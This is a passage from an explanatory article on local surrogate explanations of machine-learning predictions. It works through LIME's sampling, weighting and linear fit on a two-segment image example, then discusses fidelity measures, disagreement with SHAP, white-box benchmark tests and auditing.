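# Local surrogate explanations of machine-learning predictions: LIME, LIMETREE, and their faithfulness and consistency across classes

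## What is a local surrogate explanation, and how does LIME compute one?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a product review, and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. For one photograph, the output might be 90% tennis ball, 8% golden retriever and 2% Labrador. Some classifiers are short enough for a person to read through and see how the input led to the output, but a deep neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees is too large for that. Someone who wants to know why such a model put 90% on "tennis ball" can still treat it as a black box, which means giving it inputs and reading its outputs without using its internal workings.

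A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a black box. Its builder runs the black box on many inputs and trains a readable model, often a linear equation or a small decision tree, to reproduce the outputs. Because the surrogate learns from these outputs rather than the correct answers, a good one also reproduces the black box's mistakes, such as labeling a husky as a wolf. The builder then uses the surrogate to explain the black box. This method requires only inputs and outputs, so it works with any kind of model ("model-agnostic"), including one that is already trained and in use ("post-hoc").

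A global surrogate is meant to imitate the black-box model over all possible inputs. A local surrogate is meant to imitate it only near the input whose prediction it explains, and may be badly wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate the difference with a drawing of two classes separated by a winding boundary. No straight line can follow the whole boundary, but one can approximate it fairly well close to a single point. They add that a feature that matters a lot across all inputs may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa.

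Global surrogate explanations predate local ones. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) described TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a neural network and grows a decision tree to match its classifications. In their experiments on four data sets, none with more than 64 input features, the trees had at most 15 internal nodes and agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, hardly any of which mean anything alone. Ribeiro and his co-authors developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time and replaces the raw input with features that a person can understand. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) credit this change of features with extending surrogate explanations to images and text.

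### A picture with two segments

Suppose a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball is divided into two segments, the ball and the dog's face. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, explain a real picture that a neural network labels "tennis ball". The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Version of the picture | Ball | Face | Tennis ball | Golden retriever | Labrador |
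|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both segments kept (the original) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Only the ball kept | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Only the face kept | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Neither kept | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Covering the face lowers the probability of "tennis ball" from 0.90 to 0.70. Covering the ball instead lowers it to 0.05 and raises the probability of "golden retriever" to 0.85. With both segments covered, the black box must still distribute a total probability of 1 over its three classes, and it assigns most of it to "Labrador", though the picture no longer shows a dog.

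With only two segments, a table of four rows completely describes how the black box responds to them, so no surrogate is needed. Real pictures have more segments. Sokol and Flach cut one photograph into 11, which makes $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ versions, and a picture with 50 segments has more than $10^{15}$. With that many versions, we have to test a sample and summarise the results, and LIME is a method for doing both.

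### From one input to a set of queries

LIME starts by recoding the input as a list of on/off features, called the interpretable representation. The original input (the pixels of the photograph) is $x$, and its recoded form $x'$ is a vector of $d$ zeros and ones. Each entry stands for one interpretable feature. A 1 means the feature is as it was in the explained input, and a 0 means it has been removed or changed. The recoded form of the explained input is therefore always all ones. In the running example, $d = 2$ and $x' = (1, 1)$.

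The features depend on the kind of data. For text, they are the distinct words. For a photograph, they are segments, also called super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels that a standard segmentation algorithm such as quick shift finds. For tables, LIME first has to divide numbers such as ages and incomes into ranges, so that each feature can be "on" or "off".

The black box does not have to use these features itself. A text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers that no one can read, but LIME will still explain its predictions in terms of words. However, these features limit what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and his co-authors give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of image segments cannot explain that behaviour, since the sepia tone is in all of them.

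Next, LIME creates altered copies of the input, called perturbed samples. It represents each copy as an on/off vector, $z'$, made by randomly switching some of the ones in $x'$ to zero. Sources describe this sampling differently. In the 2016 paper, the algorithm randomly chooses how many features to pick, then picks that many at random. *GLIME* (2023), which analyzes and extends LIME, describes the image version as making every vector of zeros and ones equally likely, which is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each segment. The two schemes produce different mixtures of lightly and heavily altered copies, which affects the explanation.

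LIME has to turn each on/off vector $z'$ back into a real input, $z$, because an image or text classifier can't take $z'$ as input. This is easy with text, where LIME deletes the words whose entries are 0. In an image, the pixels of a segment whose entry is 0 still need a colour. The 2016 paper greys the segment out, while Sokol and Flach describe software that fills it with its own average colour, and neither is quite the same as removing the segment.

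Then LIME runs the black box on every copy and records the probability of one chosen class, usually the one with the highest probability for the original input. This step takes most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and his co-authors reported that 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, while explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes. The time depends on the number of copies and how long the black box takes to process each one, not on the size of the original training data.

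### Weights, loss and penalty

LIME now has a small data set of its own, with on/off vectors on one side and probabilities on the other. Before it fits anything, it gives every copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more. The weight comes from a proximity kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the explained input $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. An unaltered copy has distance 0 and weight 1. The weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows, and it falls faster when $\sigma$ is small.

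The 2016 paper suggests cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for text and Euclidean distance for images. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) note in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* that the original implementation instead compares the on/off vectors of images, using the cosine between the all-ones vector and the copy's vector. Sokol and Flach give the kernel in use as the square root of an exponential of the form above, with a default width of 0.25. This is equivalent to using the formula without the square root and with a width of about 0.35.

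With those settings, the original two-segment picture has a weight of 1, and a copy with one segment covered has a weight of about 0.50. The copy with both segments covered has a weight of about 0.0003 if its distance is set to 1, an assumption needed because the angle between a vector of zeros and any other vector is undefined. Someone has to choose the kernel width, and the choice can change the explanation a good deal. The running example gives all four versions a weight of 1, so it doesn't need a kernel width.

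LIME then looks for a surrogate $g$ that comes close to the black box on the weighted copies. It measures the gap with a weighted squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of copies LIME has drawn, $f_c(z)$ is the probability that the black box $f$ gives the chosen class $c$ on the copy $z$, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's estimate of that probability from the on/off vector $z'$ alone. For each copy, the formula squares the difference between $f_c(z)$ and $g(z')$ and multiplies the square by the copy's weight. It then adds up the results. A small total means the surrogate has high fidelity, so its outputs closely match the black box's on these copies.

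A close match is not enough, because a surrogate with hundreds of terms could match closely and still tell a reader nothing. So the full objective adds a penalty for complexity:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$G$ is the family of candidate surrogates, $\Omega(g)$ measures the complexity of a candidate $g$, and the explanation $\xi(x)$ is the candidate with the smallest sum of local approximation error and complexity. The family can be any type of model that people can read. For decision trees, $\Omega$ might be the depth of the tree, and for linear equations, the number of nonzero coefficients.

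LIME as published uses linear equations:

$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + w_2 z'_2 + \dots + w_d z'_d$$

The intercept $w_0$ is the surrogate's estimate for a copy with everything switched off, and each coefficient $w_i$ is the amount that feature $i$ adds when it is on. (The 2016 formula leaves out the intercept, but regression software normally includes one, and so does the running example.)

Ribeiro and his co-authors treat the penalty as a hard limit. It is zero for an equation with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for one with more. Finding the best $K$ features would take too long, so they approximate by first running a lasso regression, whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and keeping $K$ features. Then they fit the coefficients of those $K$ features by weighted least squares with no further penalty. In their experiments with simulated users, $K$ was 10.

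The version of LIME commonly used for images is less strict about sparsity. Sokol and Flach describe it as a ridge regression, as does *GLIME*, meaning that it penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. This shrinks coefficients but seldom makes one exactly zero, so nearly every segment keeps a nonzero coefficient, and the software shortens the explanation only when it selects which segments to display. LIME is usually summarised as a "sparse linear model", which therefore describes the text version better than the common image version.

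*LIMETREE* (2025), the journal version of Sokol and Flach's work, keeps the same objective with two adjustments. It divides the loss by the total weight of the copies, which turns the sum into an average and makes losses comparable between samples of different sizes. It also measures complexity as the share of nonzero coefficients, so the penalty also lies between 0 and 1.

### The fit, worked out

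For the two-segment picture, take "tennis ball" as the class, give the four versions equal weight and leave out the penalty. Let $w_1$ belong to the ball and $w_2$ to the face. The loss is then

$$(0.90 - w_0 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + (0.70 - w_0 - w_1)^2 + (0.05 - w_0 - w_2)^2 + (0.05 - w_0)^2$$

It is smallest where its derivative with respect to each of the three unknowns is zero. That condition gives three equations:

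$$4w_0 + 2w_1 + 2w_2 = 1.70$$

$$2w_0 + 2w_1 + w_2 = 1.60$$

$$2w_0 + w_1 + 2w_2 = 0.95$$

Halving the top equation gives $2w_0 + w_1 + w_2 = 0.85$. Subtracting this from the middle equation leaves $w_1 = 0.75$, and subtracting it from the bottom one leaves $w_2 = 0.10$. Substituting both values into the top equation gives $w_0 = 0$.

The ball's coefficient of 0.75 is the average of two gains. When the face is visible, the ball raises the probability of "tennis ball" from 0.05 to 0.90, a gain of 0.85. When the face is covered, the ball raises it from 0.05 to 0.70, a gain of 0.65. The face's coefficient is likewise the average of its gains, which are 0.20 when the ball is visible and 0 when it is covered.

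LIME explains one class at a time, so the other two classes need fits of their own, and the same calculation gives these results:

| Class | Intercept | Ball | Face | Surrogate on the original | Black box on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 0 | +0.75 | +0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Golden retriever | 0.4675 | −0.535 | +0.265 | 0.1975 | 0.08 |
| Labrador | 0.5325 | −0.215 | −0.365 | −0.0475 | 0.02 |

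In the last row, the surrogate's estimate for the original picture is $0.5325 - 0.215 - 0.365 = -0.0475$, a negative "probability". This is possible because the surrogate is a linear equation, and the fitting does not keep its output between 0 and 1. *LIMETREE* warns that such values may confuse people who expect a probability.

The estimate for "golden retriever" is a worse error than the negative estimate for "Labrador". It is 0.1175 above the black box's 0.08, which makes the class look more than twice as likely as the black box predicts, and readers won't notice because 0.1975 is a plausible probability. The estimate for "Labrador", −0.0475, is 0.0675 below the black box's 0.02, but a reader who sees it will probably conclude, correctly, that the class is very unlikely.

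Both errors have the same cause. The equation assigns each segment a fixed effect, but in this black box the effect of one segment depends on whether the other is visible. With the ball in view, the face adds only 0.03 to "golden retriever" (from 0.05 to 0.08). With the ball covered, it adds 0.50 (from 0.35 to 0.85). The fitted coefficient of +0.265 is halfway between these effects, so it is too high when the ball is in view and too low when it is covered.

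### Reading the coefficients

LIME's explanation is the set of coefficients. A positive coefficient means that keeping the feature raises the probability of the chosen class, on average over the weighted copies, and a negative one means that keeping it lowers that probability. Coefficients from the same fit are comparable because every feature ranges from 0 to 1. In the running example, a user who asks about "tennis ball" would learn that keeping the ball raises the probability a lot and keeping the face raises it a little.

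LIME's software can show an image explanation in two ways. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes the default, which cuts out the segments with the highest coefficients and shows them alone. The user decides how many segments to show, and LIME offers no rule for choosing the number. The alternative is a heatmap that colours every segment by its coefficient, including negative ones. The same paper adds that the ratios between coefficients matter, but their absolute scale matters little. In the worked example the scale is meaningful because 0.75 is an average change in probability, but a ridge penalty would have shrunk the number.

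LIME's explanations can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy hides, and can help people understand its mistakes. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar, Inception ranked "electric guitar" first with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The segments that LIME picked out for "electric guitar" contained the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

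Theory also gives some support for reading coefficients as influence. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses the version of LIME for tables of numbers when the black box is linear. On average, LIME's coefficients are then proportional to the partial derivatives of the black box at the explained input, so a feature that the black box responds to strongly gets a large coefficient. However, a linear black box is the easiest case, and the same analysis proves that changing one of LIME's settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

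### Three exchangeable modules

Most of the steps above could have been done differently. In their 2019 paper, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and their co-authors argue that LIME is one of many ways to assemble a surrogate explainer, although people often speak of it as the only one. Their framework, bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself"), splits any local surrogate explainer into three modules.

The interpretable representation translates between the original input and the on/off features, in both directions where possible. Data sampling produces the altered copies and runs the black box on them. Explanation generation covers everything after that, which *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) divides into selecting features, weighting the copies, training the surrogate and extracting an explanation from it. For photographs, LIME uses segments with a covering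 colour as the representation, random on/off vectors for sampling, and a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the explanation.

The split lets someone change one part and keep the rest. Kleinlein and his co-authors kept the segments and the ridge regression, but instead of painting segments over as LIME does, they blurred them, added noise or altered their contrast so that the copies looked more like real photographs. They also tried replacing the cosine distance with a measure of how similar two pictures look to people.

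The surrogate in the explanation module need not be linear. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and their co-authors compared two surrogates for the same random-forest prediction on an artificial data set with two numerical features and a curved boundary between a red and a blue class. The linear surrogate produced two coefficients, −1.10 and 0.69, which according to the paper carry no particular meaning because the features were raw numbers rather than on/off values. The decision tree produced a rule that predicts blue if the horizontal feature is at most 0.265 or the vertical one is above 0.609. The tree also followed the nearby boundary more closely. Coefficients show how much each feature matters, but a user may well want a rule that gives the conditions under which the prediction is blue.

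The modules are interchangeable, but they constrain each other. For images and text, the sampler has to draw on/off vectors, because random changes to single pixels or letters would be meaningless. For tables, it can sample either on/off vectors or the original numbers. If it samples the original numbers, the sampler itself has to stay near the explained input while still reaching points where the black box's output changes, or the surrogate will have nothing to fit. A linear surrogate needs features that are on a common scale and reasonably independent of one another. A surrogate that predicts a single probability can explain only one class at a time.

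Later work has largely taken the same approach. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts the many variants of LIME by the step they alter: feature generation, sample generation or feature attribution. For example, DIME, which explains models that answer questions about pictures, builds features for the picture and the question in parallel. DLIME changes the sampling by taking the nearest neighbours of the explained input. Another variant trains a forest of decision trees as the surrogate.

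## What does it mean for a surrogate to be faithful?

Suppose LIME draws 5,000 copies of the photograph of the dog and the ball with patches painted over, and its linear equation closely matches the neural network on all of them. The equation can then stand in for the network on pictures altered this way. But people who read the coefficients usually want to know how the network would treat similar ordinary photographs, with the ball a little further left or the light a little dimmer, or what the network computes to arrive at "tennis ball". A close match on the altered copies doesn't guarantee that the equation describes either of these.

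A surrogate that matches the model perfectly on altered copies of a photograph may still not match it on ordinary photographs. The four-row table in the running example is exact, but it has no row for a picture in which the dog has turned its head. With tabular data, the copies may combine values that no real case has, such as an age of 19 and 30 years in the same job. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that explanations should depend only on "on-manifold" behaviour, meaning how a model treats realistic inputs. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may work differently. If two of them treat every realistic applicant alike and differ only on 19-year-olds with 30 years of service, an explainer that queries those impossible applicants can make the models look different even though they are the same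 for practical purposes.

It is even harder to learn how the network computes its outputs. One network might recognise a tennis ball by its yellow-green colour and another by its curved white seam. Covering the ball removes both, so the two networks could produce the same four rows, and LIME would then give them identical coefficients. A photograph of a blue tennis ball would distinguish the two networks. But two networks could also agree on every possible picture and still compute their answers differently, as two people can sort a pack of cards into the same order by different methods. No method that uses only outputs can detect such a difference. A surrogate's faithfulness can therefore mean, at most, that it correctly describes how the black box's outputs depend on its inputs.

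Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to a person. A large positive coefficient for the ball would look right for "tennis ball" even if the network had relied on the grass. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was useful because it looked absurd. Rahnama (2023) notes in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that some evaluations with human subjects assume that an accurate explanation should resemble human reasoning. Such evaluations reward plausibility, and can therefore penalize a faithful explanation of a black box that relies on the wrong features.

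### Measuring the match

Averaged over the weighted copies, LIME's squared loss is:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)}$$

In the running example, with equal weights, this average is 0.0025 for "tennis ball", 0.0138 for "golden retriever" and 0.0046 for "Labrador". Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is on the same scale as the probabilities. The RMSE is 0.05, 0.1175 and 0.0675 for the three classes, respectively.

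Whether an error of 0.0675 is large depends on how much the black box's outputs vary in the first place. Local R-squared takes this into account by comparing the surrogate with a constant:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z) - \bar f_c\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar f_c$ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. R-squared is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one that does no better than always predicting this average, and negative for one that does worse. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, define fidelity as the unweighted R-squared and compute it on perturbed samples.

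For "tennis ball", the squared errors add up to 0.01 and the squared deviations from the average to 0.5825, so R-squared is about 0.98. It is about 0.87 for "golden retriever" and 0.91 for "Labrador". The missing part is the interaction between the ball and the face:

$$I = f_c(1,1) - f_c(1,0) - f_c(0,1) + f_c(0,0)$$

The interaction is the effect of the face with the ball in view minus its effect with the ball covered. It is $0.08 - 0.05 - 0.85 + 0.35 = -0.47$ for "golden retriever", +0.20 for "tennis ball" and +0.27 for "Labrador". In every row of the table, the linear equation is off by exactly a quarter of the interaction's size, or 0.1175 for "golden retriever". Adding a single term, $w_{12} z'_1 z'_2$, would remove all of the error.

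*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) recommends including interaction terms, on the grounds that leaving them out makes explanations simpler but less accurate. However, its method, iBreakDown, reported a few interactions in models that had none. The number of possible pairwise interactions also grows quickly, from 55 for an image with 11 segments to 1,225 for one with 50. A longer explanation may fit the model better but be harder to use.

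Different measures of fidelity can give quite different impressions of the same surrogate. In all four versions of the picture, the class with the highest estimate from the three linear equations is also the black box's top class, so the surrogate's label agreement is perfect. Yet the "golden retriever" equation gives more than twice the black box's probability on the original picture. R-squared, by contrast, can make a surrogate with small errors look poor. If a fourth class had probabilities of 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0 in the four rows, the best linear surrogate would always predict 0.01. Its R-squared would be 0, even though its predictions would all be within one percentage point of the black box's.

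*To trust or not to trust an explanation* adds two measures that are closer to how a user might use an explanation. Local concordance compares the surrogate with the black box on the explained input. Prescriptivity measures how well the explanation shows a user what to change in the input to get a different classification. In the running example, the explanation prescribes covering the ball to change the "tennis ball" classification. This works, because the black box then assigns 0.85 to "golden retriever".

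Most of these figures come from the copies used to fit the surrogate, and a surrogate can do worse on new points. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) tested surrogates on 50,000 newly generated points around each explained input. On a wine data set with 13 features, at LIME's default kernel width, LIME's average RMSE was 0.499 when the black box was a neural network and 0.652 when it was naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. For comparison, a surrogate that always predicted a probability of 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5. Their method, which joins linear pieces into one surface and samples closer to the input, reduced the errors to 0.202 and 0.245. Because the test points were synthetic, these results do not show how well the surrogate would do on real wines.

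### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. An explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original any more. Anything simpler must be wrong on some inputs, and the person relying on it does not know which. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, report her conclusion that nobody should use methods such as LIME and SHAP for high-stakes decisions. (SHAP is a rival to LIME, described below.)

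In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) had already drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. They wrote that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that people need an approximation of a complex model because they cannot understand the model itself.

Rudin's argument is strongest when "perfect" means perfect on every input. The four-row table is perfect on its four pictures, but it is not a neural network. It shows only what happens when someone covers the ball or the face. A partial account can still be enough to answer a specific question correctly, and here even the imperfect linear surrogates are. Suppose a user asks whether the network would still choose "tennis ball" with the ball covered. The surrogates estimate 0.10 for "tennis ball" and 0.73 for "golden retriever", while the network gives 0.05 and 0.85, so the user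 would correctly conclude from the surrogates that it would not.

They do worse if the user asks how much the face counts towards "golden retriever". The true effect depends on whether the ball is in view, which a single coefficient can't show. So it makes more sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, relative to a question and a set of inputs, than as all or nothing.

This reply to Rudin works only if someone has checked the surrogate on the inputs in question. A loan applicant who asks what would happen with a higher income is asking about a realistic input, and a surrogate that fits randomly altered copies of the application well may still be wrong about that input. The reply is also much weaker where a readable model would predict about as well as the black box, because approximating the black box then has no advantage.

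### When methods give different answers

Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2024) interviewed data scientists and measured how often leading methods disagree. They found that the methods often disagreed and that practitioners tended to resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. The 2022 preprint reports that 84% of interviewees had run into the problem in their daily work. Methods can disagree even on simple data sets. Rahnama's blog post *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS* shows LIME and SHAP disagreeing strongly about one prediction of a random forest that was 99.9% accurate on Iris, a small set of flower measurements.

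SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives each feature its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. This value is the average change in the output from switching the feature on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the features. For "golden retriever", switching on the ball before the face changes the probability by −0.30, and switching it on after the face changes it by −0.77, so the ball's Shapley value is the average, −0.535. The Shapley values and the output with everything off always add up to the output for the explained input. KernelSHAP, the usual version for black boxes, only estimates these values.

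The next table shows three linear explanations of "golden retriever" applied to the same four pictures. The default weights are those worked out earlier for LIME's image software.

| | Black box | LIME, equal weights | LIME, default weights | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both segments kept | 0.08 | 0.1975 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only the ball kept | 0.05 | −0.0675 | 0.05 | −0.185 |
| Only the face kept | 0.85 | 0.7325 | 0.85 | 0.615 |
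| Neither kept | 0.35 | 0.4675 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Ball's coefficient | | −0.535 | −0.77 | −0.535 |
| Face's coefficient | | +0.265 | +0.03 | +0.265 |

All of these columns are calculated correctly. They differ because the black box has an interaction of −0.47 that no linear equation can represent, and each method distributes the resulting error differently. Equal weights spread it over all four pictures. The default weights put nearly all of it on the picture with both segments covered, which has very little weight, so the weighted R-squared is above 0.999 even though the estimate for that picture is off by 0.47. Shapley values are exact when both segments are visible or both are covered, and off by 0.235 when only one is covered.

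*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that no single additive explanation can perfectly describe a model with non-additive parts. For the same reason, no linear method can be the most accurate everywhere. In this example, the default weights are the better choice if small changes to the original picture matter most, and equal weights are better if all four pictures matter equally.

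The columns also show that agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. Equal-weight LIME and SHAP give identical coefficients for the ball and the face, but both leave out the interaction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement when training the black box. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the model being explained, and two explanations can still agree and both be wrong.

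Some apparent disagreements between LIME and Shapley values come from treating them as measures of the same thing. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes LIME's coefficients, which show how steeply the output changes around the input, from Shapley values, which divide the output's value among the features. A feature may account for much of a high probability even if small changes to it make little difference. According to the paper, tests that treat Shapley values as sensitivities are therefore ill-posed.

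### Tests with known answers

To find out which explanation is right, researchers need something to compare it with. They often remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes a lot. In the running example, covering the ball lowers the output for "tennis ball" far more than covering the face does, which matches the order of the coefficients.

Rahnama argues that such tests have a "blame problem". In his example, an image network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME gives high importance to the bird's body. After someone blanks out those segments, the network still predicts a bird. This would count against LIME in the test, but he thinks the network may be at fault for giving confident answers about strange pictures. His argument is only partly convincing, because a surrogate is supposed to describe the black box with all its faults,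 and the network really does ignore the missing body in covered pictures. The argument is much stronger if the explanation is meant to be about ordinary photographs of birds.

A more direct test uses a transparent model, whose feature effects anyone can calculate. Rahnama and colleagues did this with linear regression on 20 tabular data sets, and with logistic regression and naive Bayes on 20 others. Logistic regression does not produce a probability by simple addition, but its log odds (the logarithm of the probability of a class divided by the probability of the alternative) are a plain sum:

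$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_M x_M$$

The true contribution of feature $j$ is therefore $w_j x_j$. Naive Bayes has a similar sum. The researchers used LIME and SHAP to explain the log odds, with 5,000 samples per explanation, and compared each method's ranking of the features by importance with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. They expected a good method to average above 0.7.

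The published results differ between the six classification data sets without categorical features (such as occupation) and the 14 with them. The table gives the average rank correlations, including a separate average for each group, calculated from the results for each data set.

| Model explained | Data sets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, all | 20 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
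| Logistic regression, numerical features only | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, some categorical features | 14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Naive Bayes, all | 20 | 0.137 | 0.228 |
| Naive Bayes, numerical features only | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Naive Bayes, some categorical features | 14 | −0.06 | 0.11 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that these methods pass the test for linear regression but fail it for the two classifiers, and that people cannot currently trust them for high-stakes classification. They suggest that the classifiers may have more complex boundaries, or that linear surrogates may be poorly suited to probabilities. Neither suggestion explains the logistic regression results very well, because the explainers received log odds, which are as linear as the output of linear regression. LIME's average for logistic regression is 0.84 on purely numerical data, close to its 0.885 for linear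 regression, but drops sharply on data with categorical features.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that when a black-box model is a sum of separate effects, LIME's explanation also separates them, and a feature that the model does not use gets no weight.

Part of the problem may be the definition of the true effect. The researchers encode a category such as occupation as one column per occupation, with a 1 in the applicant's own column and 0 in the rest. A column that holds 0 contributes $w_j \times 0 = 0$ to the sum. But changing that 0 to 1 could still change the output substantially, and a method that measures the effect of changes may give the column a large coefficient. In that case LIME and the benchmark measure different things. The explanations would still be wrong for a user who wants the contributions, but "LIME fails on logistic regression" is too simple a summary.

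The scores also depend on how the inputs are scaled. Rescaling them to a fixed range, rather than standardising them, lowered LIME's average for logistic regression from 0.258 to 0.165 but hardly changed the models' predictive accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), gave LIME an average of 0.497 for logistic regression on 20 data sets with the same names. Results also vary within a data set. On Adult, a standard set of census records, LIME's accuracy ranged from the highest possible to the lowest. Neither LIME nor SHAP has a rule for withholding explanations that are likely to be bad.

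In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ran a similar test on formulas, neural networks and additive models whose feature effects they could derive exactly. Across thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones, every explainer eventually assigned importance to the wrong features, as in the running example, especially when features interacted.

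These tests are more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them, because a method that succeeds on transparent models may still fail on a deep network. For models without known effects, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* proposes AXE, a framework that rates an explanation by whether it picks out the features that best predict the model's outputs. AXE joins many other metrics, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that their number still leaves users unsure how to choose a method. In the tests by Rahnama and colleagues, the explanations that did best when the researchers removed important features were often not the closest to the true effects.

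### Checking an explanation from outside

Researchers can run a black box as often as they like, but a person refused a loan usually has one decision and, at best, one explanation of it, which is too little to check whether the explanation is faithful. In the running example, the surrogate estimates 0.85 for "tennis ball" by adding 0.75 for the ball and 0.10 for the face. An explanation with the two coefficients swapped would also give 0.85. To tell which is right, the recipient would need the black box's outputs for other versions of the picture, which they don't have. They also can't assume good faith, because people who supply explanations can manipulate them.

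Customers could pool their decisions and explanations, or give them to an auditor, but a local explanation applies only to inputs near the one it explains, and two customers are rarely near each other when there are many features. Suppose an explanation holds within 10% of the range of each feature on either side, and customers are spread evenly over 20 independent features. The chance that another customer falls inside that neighbourhood is at most $0.2^{20}$, or about one in 100 trillion. Real customers cluster, so the actual chance is higher, but the auditor may still find few pairs to compare, and fewer still if the neighbourhood is smaller. LIME's explanations don't normally state the size of the neighbourhood, so someone could dismiss a mismatch by saying the other customer was too far away.

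An auditor can check a surrogate much better if she can query the black box directly. She can choose realistic variations of a customer's case, run the black box on them and compare its outputs with the surrogate's estimates. She also needs the surrogate's intercept and the rules that turn a case into on/off features, because she can't calculate those estimates from a list of the most important features alone.

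## What happens when parts of an image or a text are switched off?

The rules that turn a case into on/off features also determine which questions a user can ask about it. If the tennis ball is a single segment, LIME can estimate how much the ball matters, but not whether its seam matters more than its colour. If the segmentation cuts the ball into four pieces and joins one of them to the grass, LIME will estimate a single effect for that mixed segment, so the user can't separate the effect of the ball from that of the grass.

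Quick shift, LIME's usual segmentation algorithm, groups pixels that are close together in position and colour. In one picture from *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), it produces 72 segments. Because the algorithm follows contrast, the segments don't always match the edges of objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work with medical images, reports that the segments become unusable when one object partly hides another or when the image is noisy. Noise can also make some segments much larger than others, and this changes which areas LIME marks as relevant.

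For text, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) lists alternatives to single words, such as word stems (which would treat "explain" and "explained" as one feature) or groups of neighbouring words.

The rules also have to define what a 0 means. LIME can delete a word from a text, but it can only cover a segment of an image. Covering a segment is a reasonable substitute for removing it only if the cover hides what was there and adds nothing that affects the prediction.

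### Covering a segment with its mean colour

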